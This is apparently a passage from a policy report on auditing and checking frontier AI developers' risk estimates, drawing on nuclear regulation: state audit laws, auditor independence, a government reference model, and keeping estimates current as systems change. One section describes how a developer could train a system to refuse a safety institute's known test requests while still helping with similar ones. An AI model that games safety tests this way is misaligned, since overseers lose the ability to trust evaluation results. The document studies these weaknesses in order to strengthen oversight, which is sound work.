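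All four might correctly confirm the 50 successes. But the developer tested the wrong kind of network, so the $10 million estimate could still be half what it should be, however thoroughly the auditor checked the test records. A risk model could also appear to reach Grade 2 on every requirement because someone fabricated the evidence, and a peer review team with two weeks would have little chance of noticing. A useful audit report would therefore give both ratings, for example "Grade 1, checked at AAL-2".

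The proposal does let auditors judge risk. At AAL-2 they would verify most or all of a developer's safety case, and in one sample conclusion the auditor agrees that the risk is currently low. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed auditing criteria exist for frontier AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is notoriously hard to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Two honest auditors with the same access could therefore disagree about whether a risk is low.

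### Illinois

In early July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. California and New York had already imposed transparency and reporting duties (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in 2028. They apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

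The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Under that section, a developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds and safeguards, but the section doesn't require the developer to give a probability. A developer could compare its system with a threshold, call the risk "low" and pass the audit, provided its framework said it would do that.

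Two provisions might lead the auditor to examine risk estimates more closely. The section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. To check compliance, an auditor would need some idea of whether a "very low" rating had a reasonable basis. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If the framework adopted a standard for risk models, the developer would have to follow it and the auditor would have to check that it did. But a developer could probably satisfy this provision without adopting such a standard, and no court has yet interpreted either provision.

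The Act's definition of catastrophic risk would also exclude the ransomware estimate. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it would take 2,000 of the hypothetical attacks in one incident to reach $1 billion. A cyberattack also counts only if the AI system acts without meaningful human oversight, whereas the criminals in the example direct their AI system.

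Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking or make them read documents on its premises. The lead auditor must sign the report, and Brundage and colleagues say this requirement has improved results in financial auditing. The report must describe any material deviations from the section and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

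TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), however, Latham & Watkins expects few candidates in the short term to combine AI safety expertise, audit experience and independence.

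TechNet's objection applies more to an auditor who judges a risk estimate than to one who checks whether a company followed its own procedure. Illinois asked mainly for the procedural check, which partly avoided the problem but left the estimate largely unexamined. The penalties are also modest, at most $1 million for a first violation, about the price of one AAL-2 audit, and at most $3 million for later ones.

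### California

California has started by regulating the auditors. SB 813 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Neither law appears to require developers to hire an auditor. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license such auditors.

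A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 distinguishes two kinds of audit, one that checks whether an AI system complies with state law and one that assesses it against an "advanced safety standard". The second could include the developer's risk estimate if the standard set requirements for risk models. The working groups therefore matter more than the registry for checking estimates, because even a qualified auditor on an official list needs something to compare the estimate with.

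### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agrees to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

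The outsider is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", in the wording reproduced by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A competent auditor might have discovered much sooner that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for some contractor traffic. But filters can work as intended while the developer underestimates how many criminals get past them.

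Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it also does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different assessments. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the Accord's text supports the complaint.

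| Rule | Status | What the auditor judges | Does this include the risk estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Compliance with the Act's main section and the developer's own framework | Only indirectly, through the ban on misleading statements or a standard that the framework adopts |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Binding, mainly concerning auditors | In an earlier version, compliance with state law or an advanced safety standard | Possibly, depending on the standard |
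| White House Accord | Voluntary | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | No |

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports went further than these rules require, because METR judged the argument for the rating. In one review, it disputed the support for a "very low" rating, and in the other, it disputed Anthropic's reading of an early warning threshold.

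The disagreement over whether a system has crossed a threshold is partly about whether the company applied its own framework correctly, so an Illinois auditor would have reason to examine it. Whether the evidence supports "very low" is a judgement about the risk assessment itself, so an auditor who checked only compliance could find that Anthropic had followed every step of its framework and never notice the weak argument.

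METR's work also shows that an outside reviewer can identify specific gaps in a developer's reasoning without a common standard. But a second reviewer with different expectations might have accepted the same argument, and METR had no formal power to make Anthropic resolve its criticisms.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a long period instead of visiting once a year. In September, Amodei called for embedded third-party evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to having them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

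The closest equivalent in the auditing proposal is AAL-3, in which auditors examine major training runs, releases and safety exceptions as they happen. This timing can help them catch mistakes that an annual audit would miss or find too late. Suppose a company makes 50 important safety decisions in a year and three are seriously wrong. An annual auditor who examines ten at random has only about an even chance of seeing any of the three, and by then the company has already acted on them. An evaluator who sees all 50 before the company acts could object to each of the three.

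Before the attack on Hugging Face, an embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have connected the warning signs that different teams saw. But someone with authority would also have had to listen to the evaluator, since OpenAI's own responders saw no need to stop the test.

Embedded evaluators could also keep their own count of events such as staff disabling a filter by mistake. A reviewer could then compare that count with the developer's figures.

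Embedded evaluators, who spend every day with a company's staff, may come to share their assumptions. The nearest nuclear equivalents are the NRC's resident inspectors, who work full-time at the plants but answer to the government. An embedded evaluator whose access depends on a contract with the developer is in a weaker position. Rotating evaluators between companies would help them stay independent, although developers would then worry about their secrets reaching competitors.

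### The credit-rating objection

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed. AI auditors could be similarly tempted to favour the developers that hire them. Brundage and colleagues want to prohibit payments that depend on an audit's result, as Illinois does, but acknowledge that this is not enough. An auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access.

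The usual reply is that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that signed off on Enron's books and collapsed as a result. The case shows that the punishment can be severe, but also that the risk of it doesn't always deter auditors.

Whether reputation is enough to deter lenient audits depends partly on how likely leniency is to be discovered. Suppose an audit firm has five AI developers as clients, and each will pay it $1 million a year for the next five years. A critical report has a 30% chance of losing the firm that client, an expected loss of $1.5 million. A lenient report has a 2% chance of causing a scandal that would lose it all five clients, an expected loss of $0.5 million, so the firm is better off being lenient. If an oversight body re-examined a fifth of all audits and detected half the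 lenient ones it looked at, the chance of exposure from these checks alone would be 10%. The expected loss from a lenient report would rise to $2.5 million, and the firm would be better off reporting honestly.

In one respect, AI auditors may be under less pressure to be accurate than the rating agencies were, because their errors could take longer to show. Mortgage securities failed in large numbers within a few years, so investors could see that the ratings were wrong. If an auditor wrongly approves an estimate of one catastrophe per 100,000 years when the true rate is one per 1,000, there is still a 99% chance that none will occur in the next ten years.

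The small number of developers makes independence harder still. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence if the client provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that worked only for five equally large developers would get 20% of its fees from each, so it would need substantial other business to stay under either limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

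### Changing who chooses and who pays

With pooled funding, developers would not pay their auditors directly. At $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of five developers would cost $5 million a year, which the companies could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue. The Illinois Act is a partial precedent because, according to Latham & Watkins, it lets the state charge large developers pro rata fees to cover its administrative costs. Brundage and colleagues would require AAL-3 audits to be paid for by a source other than the audited company, and they want progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026.

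But if developers can still choose whom the fund pays, auditors will want to please them. Having a third party assign auditors addresses this more directly. Suppose there are five developers and five qualified firms, one of which is known to be lenient. All five developers might hire that firm if they could choose freely, but under random assignment each would have only a one in five chance of getting it. The third party could draw separately from firms with expertise in biology and firms with expertise in cybersecurity, as long as each field had enough of them.

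Accreditation mainly protects against incompetence. It would do little to stop developers from choosing the most lenient accredited auditor unless the accrediting body also inspected finished audits and could remove firms that did them badly. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body with these powers, whose standards would need government approval. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron and other accounting scandals. The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also intends to accredit auditors, but the companies would then have a say in who is qualified to audit them.

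Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the already small pool of qualified auditors, because many AI experts hold shares in the companies they might audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the audited company but let other team members hold them if they disclose them. If a long waiting period would exclude too many recent employees, those people could work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor with no such ties. This seems a reasonable compromise while few people can do the work, though the lead auditor would still rely on people with something to gain from the result.

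Giving auditors a right to publish would be the easiest remedy to adopt, since it needs no new institution. In Illinois, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The developer chooses the redactions, though it must describe and justify them as far as confidentiality allows. It could therefore put "substantially complied" at the top of its summary and remove some of the auditor's sharpest criticism as a trade secret. A contract could instead let the auditor publish its own conclusions after a fixed period, withholding only specific technical details. It could also let the auditor say publicly that a redaction had changed the report's meaning or that the developer had denied it necessary access.

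## A government reference model to check developers' estimates

Outside auditors and embedded evaluators usually start from the developer's estimate, so if the developer left out a whole group of criminals, these reviewers may miss it too. The NRC gets a second estimate by keeping its own risk models of US plants, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models. A government could keep a similar reference model for AI, to estimate the same harms as the developer from partly different evidence.

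### How the NRC builds and uses SPAR models

Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre, builds the models for the NRC. They grew out of simplified event trees that analysts used in the early 1980s to study incidents. According to the NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013), there were 79 models for more than 100 reactors, since nearly identical reactors at the same site can share a model.

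All the models are built the same way and mostly use industry-average failure rates. Their fault trees are generally less detailed than the operators' own. The NRC aims only for Capability Category I, the lowest grade in the joint standard, and accepts that a SPAR model will fall short of it in places. In 2009 the industry's reactor owners' groups helped peer-review two of the models. The reviewers found them suitable for checking an operator's PRA and for prompting questions about it, so a reference model can be useful even if it is cruder than the model it checks.

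According to NRC's *SPAR Model Technical Support for Model Users and Risk Informed Programs* (2017), an agreement with the laboratory, NRC staff use the models to help judge how serious an incident or inspection finding is, review proposed licence amendments, and decide whether to alert other operators to a problem.

The NRC compared the models with operators' PRAs during site visits in 2005. About 80% of the SPAR core damage frequencies were within a factor of two of the operator's figure. Most of the differences came from using industry averages instead of the plant's own records, and a few key assumptions explained some of the larger differences. The comparison is old and covered only internal events, such as equipment failures.

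*Atomic Speedometers* (2015), a critique published by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, describes a far larger gap. It says the NRC's risk estimate for the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee was nearly 800 times the plant's own, like a radar gun showing 42,853 miles per hour when the car's speedometer shows 55. The critique seems to concern the risk added by particular faults, whereas the NRC's 80% refers to each plant's total risk. Both could be right, because errors partly cancel in a total that sums many accident sequences, but the effect of one broken generator may depend on a single assumption.

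The error can also be in the government's model. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* explains that some SPAR models count the same shared failures more than once because their builders wanted to avoid underestimating them. The models for one site with five diesel generators had seven overlapping groups of generators that could fail together. Under the new guidance, each model would have one such group.

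### A cracked fuel pipe at V.C. Summer

In November 2022, a fuel pipe began to leak during a 24-hour test of an emergency diesel generator at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina. Staff stopped the test after about six hours. Similar parts had cracked several times since 2003, and the NRC judged that the operator, Dominion Energy, should have found and fixed the underlying problem.

An NRC analyst used the SPAR model to estimate how much the fault had increased the plant's core damage frequency. NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023), an inspection report issued that October, puts the increase at 0.0000292 a year, or about 1 in 34,000. The NRC provisionally rated the finding Yellow, which means substantial safety significance. Accidents that start with a fire made up 96% of the increase and internal events 2%, so a SPAR model limited to internal events would have left out nearly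 all of it.

The analyst also listed the most important inputs on which the two models differed.

| Failure | NRC's value | Dominion's value |
|---|---|---|
| Operators fail to connect backup power from a nearby hydroelectric site | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| The same failure during a fire in the switchyard | 4.4% | 100% |
| Operators fail to control a steam-driven cooling pump after its batteries run out | 30% | 1.6% |
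| That pump fails during fires in one area of the plant | 100% | 5.9% |

When the analyst put Dominion's values into the SPAR model, the estimate rose by 23%, to 0.0000360, even though Dominion's value for controlling the pump was 19 times lower than the NRC's. The differences largely offset each other, so someone who compared only the totals would have thought the two sides broadly agreed about the plant. When the analyst doubled the 4.4% chance that operators would fail to connect backup power, the whole estimate roughly doubled, so evidence about that input was much more useful than evidence about most others.

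Dominion's own preliminary estimate was similar to the NRC's, but neither accounted for the roughly six hours that the generator would have run before the pipe failed. In that time it could have powered another pump to cool the reactor, giving staff longer to set up the portable emergency equipment that US plants bought after Fukushima. Dominion's model did not include this equipment. The NRC's did, but the analyst assumed that staff would have no time to use it in the most important sequences.

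The NRC gave Dominion 40 days to respond in writing or at a meeting open to the public. In *Regulatory Conference Supporting Documentation*, Carr (2023) submitted a 263-page contractor's report that added the portable equipment to Dominion's model. A new calculation of the reactor's heat supported the claim about the extra time. In a December letter, also titled *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023), the NRC accepted the argument and lowered the finding to White (low to moderate significance), but still planned an extra inspection. The letter gives no final figure, but the analyst had thought that halving the estimate would not change the rating, so the new analysis presumably reduced it by more than half.

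The NRC's published inputs helped Dominion find what was missing. But Dominion was looking mainly for errors that made the risk estimate too high. Its contractor's stated scope included refinements "to reduce the calculated conditional increase in risk", and nobody had hired the contractor to look for reasons the risk might be higher. The contractor did assume that the fault had lasted 169 days, slightly longer than the NRC's 162.

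### What government institutes measure now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the most obvious candidates to run an AI reference model, or at least to supply evidence for one. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that frontier developers already work with CAISI on evaluations before release and US companies have partnered with AISI. The two institutes mainly test what AI systems can do and how well safeguards hold. Neither appears to publish estimates of how much harm a particular developer's system will cause, or how often. Their results could supply inputs to the ransomware estimate, such as the chance of gaining control of a network, but they would not provide the full estimate.

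OpenAI has proposed expanding CAISI's role by requiring the most capable systems to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the centre has enough expertise and capacity. The evaluation would cover the system's capabilities, its safeguards and the "resulting risk profile of the deployed system". OpenAI does not say whether a risk profile would include a probability. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and a developer could release its system without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, so a large gap between its estimate and CAISI's might embarrass it.

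SaferAI says it has begun partnering with AI safety institutes and the European Commission to help organisations develop their own risk modelling. These partnerships could eventually lead to government reference models, but SaferAI does not say they have produced one that officials use to check developers.

### What an AI reference model would need

The suggested design below uses one library of scenarios for all developers, so that differences between their results reflect their AI systems rather than the habits of different analysts.

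| Part | Main source | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario library | Government and outside specialists | Defines the starting event, steps, end state and unit for each kind of harm |
| Attackers and attempts | Intelligence agencies, police and security companies | Gives the number of attackers of each type, including those a developer cannot see |
| Chance of success | AISI and CAISI tests of the AI system with its safeguards | Gives a value for each step |
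| Loss per success | Insurers and victims' reports | Gives all developers the same assumptions about harm outside their control |
| Developer's tests and misuse records | The developer | Fills gaps, with every borrowed value labelled |

The library could start with a dozen scenarios, perhaps adapted from SaferAI's nine cyber models. At first, the agency should compare only scenarios that appear in both the developer's model and the reference model. If the developer's total includes fraud and the reference model covers only ransomware, the agency can learn little about the quality of either model from the difference between their totals.

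The developer should submit its estimate, and the agency should finish its own, before either sees the other's. Otherwise either side could adjust uncertain inputs until the totals looked close. Outside reviewers should also grade the reference model against the same standard as the developers' models, as the owners' groups helped to do for the NRC.

### Comparing two ransomware estimates

In the invented ransomware example, the reference model might produce these figures.

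| Input | Developer | Reference model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 200 | 400 | 2 |
| Attempts per actor | 5 a year | 5 a year | 1 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 6% | 3 |
| Loss per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | 1 |
| Expected loss | $10 million a year | $60 million a year | 6 |

The sixfold gap comes from a twofold difference in the number of actors and a threefold difference in the chance of success. Ratios are easier to use here than dollars because the separate dollar increases don't sum to the combined increase. Changing only the number of actors adds $10 million to the developer's estimate, and changing only the chance of success adds $20 million, but changing both adds $50 million.

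The reviewer can divide the chance of success further. The developer used 20% for getting into the network, 25% for gaining control and 40% for causing permanent data loss. If the reference model uses 30%, 50% and 40%, the factor of three is 1.5 for getting in times 2 for gaining control. Both use 40% for data loss, so the reviewer can leave that step for later.

Some disagreement is normal. If every input in both models has the twofold uncertainty assumed earlier, and the errors are independent, the two values for any one input will be within a factor of about 2.7 of each other 90% of the time. The totals will be within a factor of about 7 equally often, so the sixfold gap does not prove that anyone made a mistake. The threefold gap in the chance of success is slightly larger than the expected 2.7, which is a reason to start there.

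The reviewer would ask the developer for its tests on networks that attackers had already entered and the number of trials behind the 20% chance of getting in. To check the number of actors, the reviewer would ask both sides how they decided that two attacks came from the same criminal and whether everyone on the government's list uses this developer's system.

The answers might change both estimates. For example, half of the government's 400 actors might turn out to use a competitor's system, and new tests might support the developer's 20% chance of getting in but the government's 50% chance of gaining control. With 200 actors and a 4% chance of success, the expected loss would be $20 million, twice the developer's original figure and a third of the government's.

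A reviewer should compare the inputs even when the totals match. A reference model with 400 actors and a 1% chance of success would also give $10 million, but either the developer has missed half the criminals or the government has counted too many. The number of criminals affects the choice of safeguards, because a developer with twice as many criminal users may benefit more from better account checks.

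### Agreement based on borrowed inputs

SPAR models are only partly independent of the models they check. *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC’s PRA Models* (Dennis, Campbell and Helton, 2018) reports that their success criteria, which specify how much equipment must work and how quickly operators must act, are largely based on the industry's PRAs. The models' builders lack some of the plant information needed to decide which equipment could fail together, so they also use what they can get from operators' PRAs. Even the industry-wide failure data come from reports that operators submit to INPO, although Idaho National Laboratory reviews them.

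If the government's model uses a mistaken input from the developer, comparing the two estimates cannot reveal the mistake. Suppose CAISI cannot test the ransomware developer's system and uses the developer's 2% chance of success, but keeps its own figure of 400 actors. The reference estimate falls from $60 million to $20 million, or from six times the developer's estimate to twice, although nobody has learned anything new about the AI system.

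The NRC addresses this by recalculating some of the borrowed values. Its staff noticed that plants that should behave alike had different success criteria, so they began running their own simulations of how reactors heat up and cool down. AISI and CAISI could build their own test networks instead of rerunning the developer's tests. But if they used typical networks, as the developer did, they would confirm its estimate of a 25% chance of gaining control and repeat its error.

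The agency should therefore label each input as independent, partly independent or borrowed, and treat agreement as evidence only where the inputs have different sources. These steps would still not catch something that both sides forgot, such as the six hours of cooling at V.C. Summer.

### AI systems that change faster than reactors

A plant's basic design lasts for decades, so the NRC can improve the same SPAR model over many years. But the NRC acknowledges practical limits on keeping up with changes at more than 100 plants. Zoulis (2021), in *PRA Counterpart Meeting*, asked operators to volunteer information for updates and warned that outdated models could mean extra work during oversight or licensing.

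If five AI developers each had four major releases a year, covering 12 scenarios for each release would require 240 reference estimates a year. Some of the work would carry over, because the cost of a ransomware attack or the quality of a typical victim's backups does not depend on which developer's system the criminals used. The institutes could concentrate on remeasuring the steps that a new AI system makes easier. But a better system may also attract more criminals, so their number would not stay fixed for long.

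Industry averages are also less useful for AI systems than for pumps. If criminals succeed 2% of the time with one developer's system and 10% with another's, an average of 6% would be wrong for both and would hide the difference the regulator most needs to know about.

### Threat data that developers cannot see

Government intelligence is one of the best reasons to have a reference model, since it may cover criminals a developer can't see. OpenAI's proposal would give CAISI data from national security agencies and access to classified computers. But if the evidence for the 400 actors is secret, the developer can't point out that half of them use a competitor's system. Dominion could correct the NRC because it could see how the NRC reached its answer.

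An agency could reduce the problem by calculating the estimate both with and without the secret data. If public sources support only 250 actors, the reference estimate is $37.5 million instead of $60 million. If both figures lead to the same decision, the secret evidence doesn't matter. Otherwise, a few of the developer's staff or an independent panel, in either case with security clearance, could examine the evidence. The panel would protect secrets better but might not know enough about the developer's users to notice the mistake.

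### How much of the model to publish

A fully public reference model would show criminals which attacks are most likely to succeed with which AI system. The library's scenarios and definitions reveal much less than the success rates for individual steps, so the agency could publish the scenarios and give each developer only its own success rates. Outside researchers could then point out missing scenarios but could not check the success rates, so the reviewers with access would be more important.

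Developers could also learn to lower the model's risk estimate without reducing the risk. If the library includes ransomware but not fraud, a company might improve its ransomware filters while fraud increased. It could also train its system on tasks that resemble the institutes' tests, so that the system refused those requests but still helped with similar ones. The agency could keep some scenarios and tests secret and change them each year. This would make the model harder to game, but would also make results harder to compare between years.

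A developer could instead focus on persuading the government to change the estimate. Suppose the $60 million figure contains four errors that each make it 25% too high and four that each make it 20% too low, so that they cancel out exactly. If the developer finds only the errors that make the figure too high, correcting them lowers the estimate to about $25 million, even though each correction is justified. The agency should therefore assign someone to look for errors that make the figure too low before it accepts a lower one.

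## Keeping the risk model current as the AI system changes

Peer review and comparison with reference models check a risk estimate for the AI system as it was on a particular date. If the developer later adds tools or loosens a filter, the estimate may no longer describe the system customers use, even if the original work was sound. Nuclear plants change more slowly, but their operators face the same problem and handle it through configuration control.

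### Maintenance and upgrades in a nuclear PRA

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200 calls for a PRA to represent the plant "as-built and as-operated". This covers procedures and failure rates as well as equipment, so a PRA can go out of date even if nobody alters the plant, for example if its pumps start to fail more often. The operator has to collect new data, control the versions of its computer codes, and consider the combined effect of changes not yet in the model. If it submits an application while a relevant plant change is missing from the PRA, it should show by recalculation that the omission doesn't affect the decision.

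The NRC divides changes to the model into maintenance and upgrades. A change is an upgrade if it does any of the following:

- introduces a method that the operator has not used in this PRA before
- applies an existing method in a different context
- makes supporting requirements apply that did not apply at the last review, for example by adding a new type of hazard

Any other change to the risk model is maintenance. ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) now uses matching definitions. Earlier editions had an appendix with examples of each category.

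An upgrade needs a peer review before the operator uses the new model in an application, but the reviewers examine only what changed. Maintenance needs no review, because earlier reviewers have checked the methods and the operator has shown that it can apply them.

Neither definition depends on how much the risk estimate changes. Suppose new records show that each safety system in the invented plant fails 3 times in 100 instead of once. The estimated core damage frequency rises ninefold, from 0.00001 to 0.00009 a year, but the update counts as maintenance because the operator used the same method. A new statistical method would be an upgrade even if it left the frequency unchanged. Ignoring the size of the change in the estimate is reasonable for a nuclear plant, because other licensing rules limit the risky alterations an operator can make. Most AI developers can change their systems without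 anyone's approval, so a rule for AI should also depend on how much the risk estimate changes.

Operators don't always keep their risk models current. An NRC checklist includes whether significant plant changes reach the PRA staff and whether the operator is working through any backlog of changes awaiting evaluation. In the May 2026 edition of its maintenance inspection procedure, the NRC also called for a deeper look at configuration control in two of the inspection samples.

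### What to track in an AI system

A developer would need to track at least six things. The examples below are invented.

| Item | Example of a change | Input it could affect in the ransomware estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training improves the system's ability to find software flaws | Chance of getting into a network |
| Safeguards | Staff switch off a filter for one group of customers | Number of attempts |
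| Tools | The system can now run programs on remote computers | Chance of gaining control after a break-in |
| Instructions | The system's standing instructions now tell it to keep trying after a failure | Chance of success at every step |
| Computing budget | The system can work on a task for ten hours instead of one | Chance of success and attempts per actor |
| User access | The developer stops checking new customers' identities | Number of actors |

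Different teams may control these items, and an engineer who edits the instructions may not know that a risk model exists. The developer could configure its release software to block any unlogged change.

Under one NRC test, part of a PRA is significant if the risk would more than double were that part to fail. A developer could apply this test to its safeguards to decide which changes deserve the most attention. If a filter stops 60% of ransomware attempts, switching it off would multiply the number that get through by 2.5, so staff should treat any change to it as important.

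A developer that publishes its model's weights no longer controls most of the items in the table, because anyone who downloads the weights can choose their own tools, instructions and computing budget. Its risk model would have to cover a range of plausible systems instead of one.

### One model, two scores

Test results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show why a record of the weights alone is not enough. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, using two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to its task, passes on its actions and manages the information it has in view. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing that information. The foundation published both scores on the same day, so the difference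 does not come from progress over time.

The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other developers' systems, which is sensible for ranking models. A risk analyst, however, needs to know what the system can do with the best harness attackers are likely to have, which may be one they build after the release. A puzzle score can't be converted into a chance of breaking into a network, so these results don't show how much a harness would change the ransomware estimate. But a developer that logged only the weights would have one entry for two very different levels of performance.

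### When developers have to reassess

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power during use, serious incidents, and developments that cast doubt on earlier tests. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an update at least every six months. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves.

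A signatory can skip the six-monthly update if nothing relevant about the model has changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month. It can also skip both the update and the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise expects if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. To count as such, the model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference between the two that is likely to increase the risk.

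The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. It covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly significant gain in capability. Anthropic relies partly on a schedule, with risk reports every three to six months, and partly on similarity between models, as when it compared Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5. The October 2024 version of its policy had numerical triggers, including a fourfold increase in effective computing power and six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

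Under all these rules, the developer mainly looks for changes in the AI system or its risk, whereas a nuclear operator looks for changes in the method of assessment. A check for changes in method would be a useful addition to the AI rules. Judging by SaferAI's comparison, a developer that replaced its human experts with a language model might report a tenfold fall in risk even though its AI system had not changed. Nuclear rules would require a review of the new method, but the AI rules might not require any response.

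The AI rules also leave developers to judge what counts as a "material" or "significant" change. None of the current rules sets a numerical threshold, so a developer whose risk estimate had risen by 50% could argue that the change did or did not qualify.

### Eight weeks to estimate, seven weeks in the lead

SaferAI needed eight weeks to obtain experts' estimates for a single scenario. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that systems led its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, for a median of about seven weeks. If an estimator started work on the day a system took the lead, more than half the time another system would overtake it before the estimate was ready. At Epoch's median rate, the lead would change about 30 times in the four years that the newer nuclear licences allow between PRA upgrades.

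The comparison exaggerates the problem for any one developer, because the lead often passes between companies. A developer with four major releases a year has 13 weeks between them. But eight weeks of estimation and two weeks of peer review would take ten of those weeks, and a disputed finding could take another six. A single team estimating 12 scenarios one after another, at eight weeks each, would need 96 weeks.

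Developers can save most of this time by doing the slow work in advance. They can reuse experts' earlier answers, as SaferAI's method allows, and have experts consider the next level of benchmark difficulty while a system is still in training. This works until attackers and defences change so much that the old answers no longer apply.

If new evidence isn't ready in time, the developer can use a pessimistic value until it is. Suppose early tests suggest that an update will raise the chance of getting into a network from 20% to between 25% and 40%. At 40%, the expected loss would be $20 million a year. If the developer would make the same decision at $20 million, it can go ahead and finish the trials later.

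### A three-level rule

The rule below is a suggestion that combines the nuclear test with a limit on how far the estimate can move.

| Level | When it applies | What the developer does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Any change to the six items above, or relevant news about attackers or defences | Records the change and the inputs it could affect | Same day |
| Recalculate | The change could move an input | Repeats the affected tests and updates the total | Before release for its own changes, otherwise within two weeks |
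| Review again | The total or any input has moved by more than a quarter since the last review, or the developer has changed its methods or scope | Has outside reviewers examine the affected parts | Before release if the total reaches the regulator's limit, otherwise within a month |

The rule also applies to decreases in the estimate, since a developer has more incentive to underestimate risk than to overestimate it. A developer should still be able to install an urgent safeguard immediately and recalculate afterwards, because waiting could leave people exposed to a known danger.

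### Applying the rule to one update

Suppose an update to the AI system in the ransomware example raises the chance of getting into a network from 20% to 30%. The other two steps stay at 25% and 40%, so the overall chance of success rises from 2% to 3%. The 1,000 attempts now produce 30 successes instead of 20, and the expected loss rises from $10 million to $15 million a year.

In nuclear terms this is maintenance, because the developer used the same method with a new value. Under the three-level rule, the 50% increase requires a new review. If the regulator's limit were $15 million, as in the earlier example, the review would also have to happen before release. Three reviewers might need a week to examine the new trials and check whether the update also helps attackers gain control once they are inside. They should also ask whether the better odds will attract more criminals. If attempts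 also rose by 50%, the loss would be $22.5 million.

The developer needs enough trials to know that the change is real. With 200 trials of each version, it might see 40 break-ins before the update and 60 after. If the two versions were equally good at breaking in, a gap that large would appear by chance about once in 50 times. If the developer instead ran 200 complete attacks on each version, it would expect about 4 successes and 6, a difference that could easily be chance. Testing each step separately therefore detects changes better.

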